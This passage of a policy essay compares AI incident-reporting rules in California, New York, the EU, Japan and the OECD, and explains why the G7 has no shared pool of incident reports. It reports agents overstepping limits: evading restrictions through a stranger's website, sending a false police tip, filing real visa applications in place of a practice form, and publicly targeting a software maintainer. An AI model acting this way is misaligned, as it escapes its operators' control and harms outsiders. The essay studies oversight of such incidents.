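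Federal rules could also replace California's without an act of Congress. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal text then counts as complying with California's reporting rule. The federal text need not require any report to California, so by designating it the state could receive fewer reports.

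The federal government began to develop such standards in October. After Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents.

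*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

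This definition covers the gap that the wiki episode exposed in Action 4, because a control incident begins with the AI agent. Agents that used a stranger's website to evade restrictions fit the definition well. The false tip in Philadelphia is a less clear case, because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to use forms. But the agencies include implicit policies, and they give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

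In another case Anthropic disclosed, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them. This was a control incident with almost no harm, which neither California's law nor the EU's would normally reveal.

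The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the document creates channels to all three agencies for incidents and near misses. This is the most direct American counterpart to Action 4, and it is also voluntary.

Even a duty to report immediately would have a limited effect if companies notice incidents late. According to Hoefer, Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip in late September, more than two months after the model sent it. The police heard about it 81 days after it was sent, and for most of that time the company didn't know either. Under a 72-hour limit that ran from discovery, the police would have learned of it roughly a week earlier.

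### What Japan can ask for

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It does not require companies to report incidents. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which someone developed or used AI for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods and infringed people's rights or interests. It considers countermeasures and can then give companies guidance, advice and information.

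The law requires companies that use AI in their products or services to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalty for refusing. After the invented accident in Osaka, officials could ask the developer for its logs, the version number and an explanation of why the agent ignored pressure limits. The developer might object that a malfunction is not an "inappropriate method", but Article 16 is broad enough to allow other kinds of inquiry.

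The government must first hear about the event from someone else. In Osaka that would be easy, because the utility would have to explain the shutdown, but a less visible fault could go unnoticed. Among the regimes compared here, Japan's is the closest to Action 4, since both let the company decide whether to come forward. The main difference is that Japanese officials have a legal basis for asking questions afterwards.

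### The channels compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether reporting is enforced, and what happens afterwards.

The last of these matters most for an incident pool. The same paper also covers how to learn from a report once it arrives. The table also covers whether the recipient can tell another country about an incident. It omits the US federal channel because officials were still designing the process in October.

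| Channel | What to report | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Passing it to another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 4 | "Incidents", undefined | Developers of advanced AI, voluntarily | Industry, governments, civil society, academia | None | Protects intellectual property | No rule |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Nobody; software collects articles | The public | None | None, as records are public | Any country can read it |
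| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Confidential | May, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Serious incidents | Providers; deployers also have duties | Authority where the incident occurred | 2 to 15 days | Confidential | Must tell the Commission; may tell non-EU regulators under an arrangement |
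| California | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developers; the public may | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Exempt from public records law | Foreign governments not among the listed recipients |
| New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours | Exempt from public records law | No duty |
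| Japan | Nothing routinely; answers to official inquiries | Companies, on request | National government | None | No special rule in the AI law | No duty |

If the agent in the Osaka case ran on a frontier model that its developer had trained, and the failure counted as a loss of control, the developer would have to report the death to California within 15 days. It would have no equivalent duty under Japan's AI law. California officials could then hold a confidential account of a fault in a Japanese water system, and their list of permitted recipients includes the US federal government but not the Japanese government.

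## Why the G7 built no shared pool of incident reports

If California officials learned of a fault in a Japanese water system, neither state law nor any G7 arrangement would get their report to the Japanese government. Five explanations for the lack of a G7 arrangement are plausible: the code addresses companies, not states; nobody has the job of receiving incident reports; the OECD publishes whatever companies submit; the G7 wanted as many participants as possible; and its members kept the right to regulate in their own ways. G7 documents give some support to all five, but they mostly record what governments agreed and seldom why, so much of the case for each is inference.

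### What G7 leaders and ministers have agreed since 2023

The word "incident" does not appear in any of five statements that G7 ministers and leaders issued between October 2024 and June 2026, although four of them discuss the Hiroshima process. The G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), issued in October, covers the pilot of the OECD questionnaire and a brand for participants. The leaders' June 2025 statement on AI (G7, 2025) is mostly about helping small firms and public services adopt it. The leaders promised only to "raise awareness" of the OECD reporting framework.

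That December in Montréal, G7 ministers (2025) noted interest in the framework's "continued uptake" and encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the published reports. In Paris in May 2026, G7 ministers planned talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. Comparable assessments would help two governments judge the same model before anything goes wrong, but the ministers planned nothing similar for accidents.

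Lack of interest in technology does not explain why the G7 built no shared pool of incident reports. Digital subjects accounted for 47% of the commitments in the leaders' declarations of June 2025, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

The leaders came closest to an exchange between governments at Evian in June 2026. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing" in light of recent frontier models, and encourages more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The request is qualified by "as appropriate" and appears in a paragraph largely about finance. The Cybersecurity Working Group of the G7 (2026), which brings together national cyber authorities, also aims to improve information sharing. These groups could warn members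 about a model that helps criminals break into banks, but they are unlikely to pass on news of two overdoses in a Lyon hospital.

Bitter also quotes an Evian commitment to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This is weak evidence of a plan to pool incident reports because the commitment concerns how to assess models, although "data" could include such reports.

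The G7 has set up a group through which governments share information about computer chips. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), adopted on the same day as the pledge to monitor the Hiroshima code, ministers welcomed a Point of Contact Group on semiconductors "dedicated to facilitating information exchange". Its members planned to discuss research priorities, the effects of non-market policies and channels for coordinating in a crisis. The group started without a treaty, and ministers endorsed its continued work in December 2025.

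### A code for companies and not for states

The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance for actions by organizations", and all 11 actions are for organisations. The only duty it mentions for states is to meet their existing obligations under international human rights law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa read the code more narrowly, as addressing only developers of advanced AI systems.

A state's duty to report can be very strict. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a precedent for AI. Under a comparable duty for medical AI, the French authorities would have to report the dosing errors abroad once they learned of them.

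The voluntary code is written for companies, which explains why it does not set up an exchange of incident reports between governments, but not why governments made no separate arrangement. Ministers could have added an incident exchange to the joint projects they adopted alongside the code, or announced one in a later declaration, as they did for semiconductors.

### No body with the task of receiving incidents

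According to the UK government, a G7 working group asked the OECD for mechanisms "to monitor the voluntary application and implementation" of the code by organisations. Two years later, the OECD similarly described version 2.0 as a contribution to monitoring the code's application. The OECD therefore had a mandate to ask companies about their practices, but not to collect accident files from health ministries.

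The best objection to this explanation is that it nearly restates the fact that no pool was built. The OECD already had an expert group on incidents and a news monitor when it received its task, and it published a common reporting format the following year. It was a natural candidate to run a pool, and the explanation doesn't show why the G7 didn't ask it to.

The G7 governments probably knew of the idea. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the United Nations' AI advisory body had called for a global incident reporting system in 2023. But G7 statements record only what all members accepted, so they cannot show whether one government proposed a shared pool and another refused, or whether nobody raised it.

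Experience in other industries suggests that having an official body to receive reports matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three reporting systems, for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical American industries, eight of which have reporting systems besides independent databases. Independent AI databases lack the industry and government support that these systems have, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. These databases are therefore unlikely to produce a pool of government reports unless officials decide to contribute.

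### The OECD's rule of full publication

Because the OECD publishes every report in full, companies leave out patients' details, trade secrets and unrepaired faults. Bogen and colleagues write that public disclosures typically contain less detail than a company's internal documentation. The publication rule therefore explains well why the OECD's collection of company reports cannot also serve as an incident pool.

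The OECD's public reporting is a poor explanation of why the G7 did not create a separate pool of incident reports. The ministers adopted their work plan, which included no incident exchange, in December 2023, more than a year before the OECD published its first company report. Governments could also have opened a confidential channel beside the public one. American aviation has many reporting channels, including at least eight voluntary programmes that the Federal Aviation Administration runs for different groups of workers, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

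A better argument starts from the purpose of the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between systems for learning from accidents and systems for holding companies responsible. Few systems do both, because the two goals often call for opposite rules. For example, a company is less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine it.

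The G7 wanted accountability, and publication suits that goal. A pool meant for learning would probably need more confidentiality. On this view, the OECD was right to keep incident reports off its questionnaire, but the G7 also needed to commission a second system for them and did not. This explanation is inferred from other industries, and no G7 statement gives it as the reason.

### The preference for wide participation

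There is strong evidence that the G7 wanted broad participation. In 2024 the stated goal was a "widely accepted and efficient tool", and the OECD described version 2.0 as "designed to broaden participation". The ministers in Paris cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" as a sign of the members' commitment.

Bogen and colleagues came closest to an inside account by interviewing people who had helped design the framework. They found that the designers had tried to balance flexibility and uniformity, leaving organisations free to give as much or as little detail as they could share. The researchers also warned that asking for too much detail might discourage participation, especially by smaller companies. But they did not separate the interviews from their other evidence, so readers cannot tell which conclusions came from the designers.

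We can only infer that a request for incident reports would have driven companies away, but the inference is plausible given how strongly some submitters objected to a ranking. But some stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that the flexibility itself could put companies off, because deciding what to include takes time. A short form with fixed fields might be less work than an open question about a company's entire approach to incidents.

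A larger problem with this explanation is that a pool shared among governments would add no work for most submitters. If the French device regulator told its Canadian counterpart about the overdoses in Lyon, a French start-up filling in the OECD questionnaire would have nothing more to write. Companies might object to one government passing their reports to another, but access rules could address that without changing the questionnaire.

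Even wide participation may produce few incident reports. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have "the least institutional incentive to report" it. They call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting. If they are right, the G7 could double the number of voluntary participants and still hear about very few hazards.

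### Separate national laws

G7 governments kept their freedom to regulate differently, first in the code and again in March 2024, when ministers recognised that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". The laws that followed in the EU, several American states and Japan differ enough that pooling incident reports would take work.

However, different laws do not rule out an exchange. EU law already permits exchanges with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. Countries also have different health laws, yet they report dangerous diseases to the World Health Organization.

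The timing supports this explanation. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and the EU's duty did not apply until that August. G7 members therefore had few such reports to exchange when the G7 gave the OECD its task in 2024. Regulators of products such as medical devices may have held relevant cases, but their files did not necessarily identify the AI model involved. This explanation weakens as regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and, from January 2027, New York receive reports.

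National security could become a larger obstacle. On 12 June 2026, days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, citing national security, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. This happened too late to explain the decisions of 2023 and 2024, but Bitter argues that it made other members more worried about depending on the United States, and that they now want both technological sovereignty and cooperation. Other governments have more reason to want the US government's information about a model, but the US government may consider some of it too sensitive to share.

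The G7 probably built no shared pool because its members had little to exchange in those years and disagreed about regulation, though its statements do not confirm this. The members gave the OECD a task they could all accept. Once the reporting framework existed, ministers focused on attracting more participants and did not return to the harder question of what governments should share with one another.

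### Whether a pool was ever the aim

One could object that the lack of a pool is not a failure, because the G7 never promised one. It promised only monitoring, which the OECD framework provides. In Montréal the ministers credited the framework with "facilitating user trust" through "voluntary actions by AI providers", a reasonable purpose for published accounts of company practice.

The wording of Action 4 supports much of this view. It calls on developers to share information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", but the G7 did not ask those authorities to pass it to other countries. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the members of abandoning a pool they had announced.

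But the same words show that the governments did want to receive information about risks, and almost certainly about incidents. The code was therefore about more than published descriptions of company practice. That narrower purpose fits the OECD framework better than Action 4.

The governments also had reason to expect incidents that would matter beyond one country. In Action 1 they ask developers to consider the risk that one event could set off "a chain reaction" affecting an entire city, field of activity or community. They could have included an exchange of warnings in the more lasting rules they were working on. The members had not promised a pool, but without one they are less prepared for a danger they listed themselves.

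### Proposals for the missing parts

Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose common terms and a common format for sharing incidents. These would at least let French and Canadian authorities recognise each other's records, if both countries brought the code into national law, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest. They also suggest that the code could be extended to users and to companies that deploy AI, and it might then cover the hospital in Lyon.

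Their proposal would reduce the differences between national systems, but it would not require governments to share reports or give an organisation the job of receiving them. This seems to be a serious limit. The OECD published its common format in February 2025, after the two scholars had finished their article, and the G7 still did not create a pool, so the lack of a format was probably not the main obstacle.

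Gomez and colleagues address the problem of deciding which incidents need an international response. Their framework takes an incident through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause it?
2. Is it outside the scope, for example because existing rules exclude military systems?
3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident is escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
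4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, they are assessed together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a fault that other systems or countries may share?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

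The researchers tried the framework on ten cases, mostly real incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the escalated cases was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that had used an Anthropic coding tool against infrastructure in several countries. They issued an alert for a case in which an AI agent publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its code.

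The dosing errors in Lyon would probably lead to an alert too. Two treatable overdoses are not a catastrophe, but the faulty update could be running in other countries, and an alert would be enough for the Canadian government to check its hospitals. The German wiki is harder to classify. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents there, which would mean immediate escalation, but a flood of messages on a website that almost nobody uses hardly warrants an international emergency response.

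The test also exposed a weakness in the severity scale. The researchers escalated two cases, one involving sexualised deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. They acknowledge that ten cases are a small sample and that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion also depends on something like a pool. An official in Canada cannot tell whether a dosing error shares a cause with earlier ones without records of those errors, including cases from other developers and countries. Gomez and colleagues conclude that useful triggers first require agreed definitions and better data. Somebody would still have to create the pool, though their criteria would help governments use it and mandatory reporting would help fill it.

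Although it is about the United States, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* offers a solution to the confidentiality problem. It suggests running separate systems for learning and accountability, and discusses a "federated" arrangement in which government, industry and non-profit bodies apply one reporting standard. The G7 could adapt this by letting each member keep its own authority and laws while sharing a common set of facts in confidence. The OECD could continue to publish company practices.

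The table shows how far each proposal would remove the five causes. The last column assumes that the G7 adapted the American design.

| Cause | Habuka and Socol de la Osa | Gomez and colleagues | *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments have no duty to exchange reports | No | No | No |
| No body receives incident reports | No | No; the criteria sort incidents but name no recipient | Partly; favours official systems but names no international body |
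| The OECD publishes reports in full | No | Partly; suggests sharing anonymised data across developers | Yes, with a separate confidential channel |
| The process relies on voluntary participation | Partly, if national laws adopt the code | Yes, through mandatory reporting | Partly; considers mandatory and voluntary channels |
| Members have different laws | Partly, through common terms and formats | Partly, through common criteria | Partly, through a shared standard |

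None of the three would oblige one G7 government to tell another about an incident, and none names an international body to receive reports. The semiconductor group offers a modest model for starting to address both gaps. Ministers could ask each member to name a contact point for AI incidents and ask the OECD to keep a confidential record in its existing format. A promise to exchange reports would not be legally binding, but it would give officials in each member country a contact in the others.

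The contact points could share only what their countries' laws allowed, so Japan would still depend on the US government to pass on a Californian report about the pumps in Osaka. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have the most influence over whether ministers discuss such a group.
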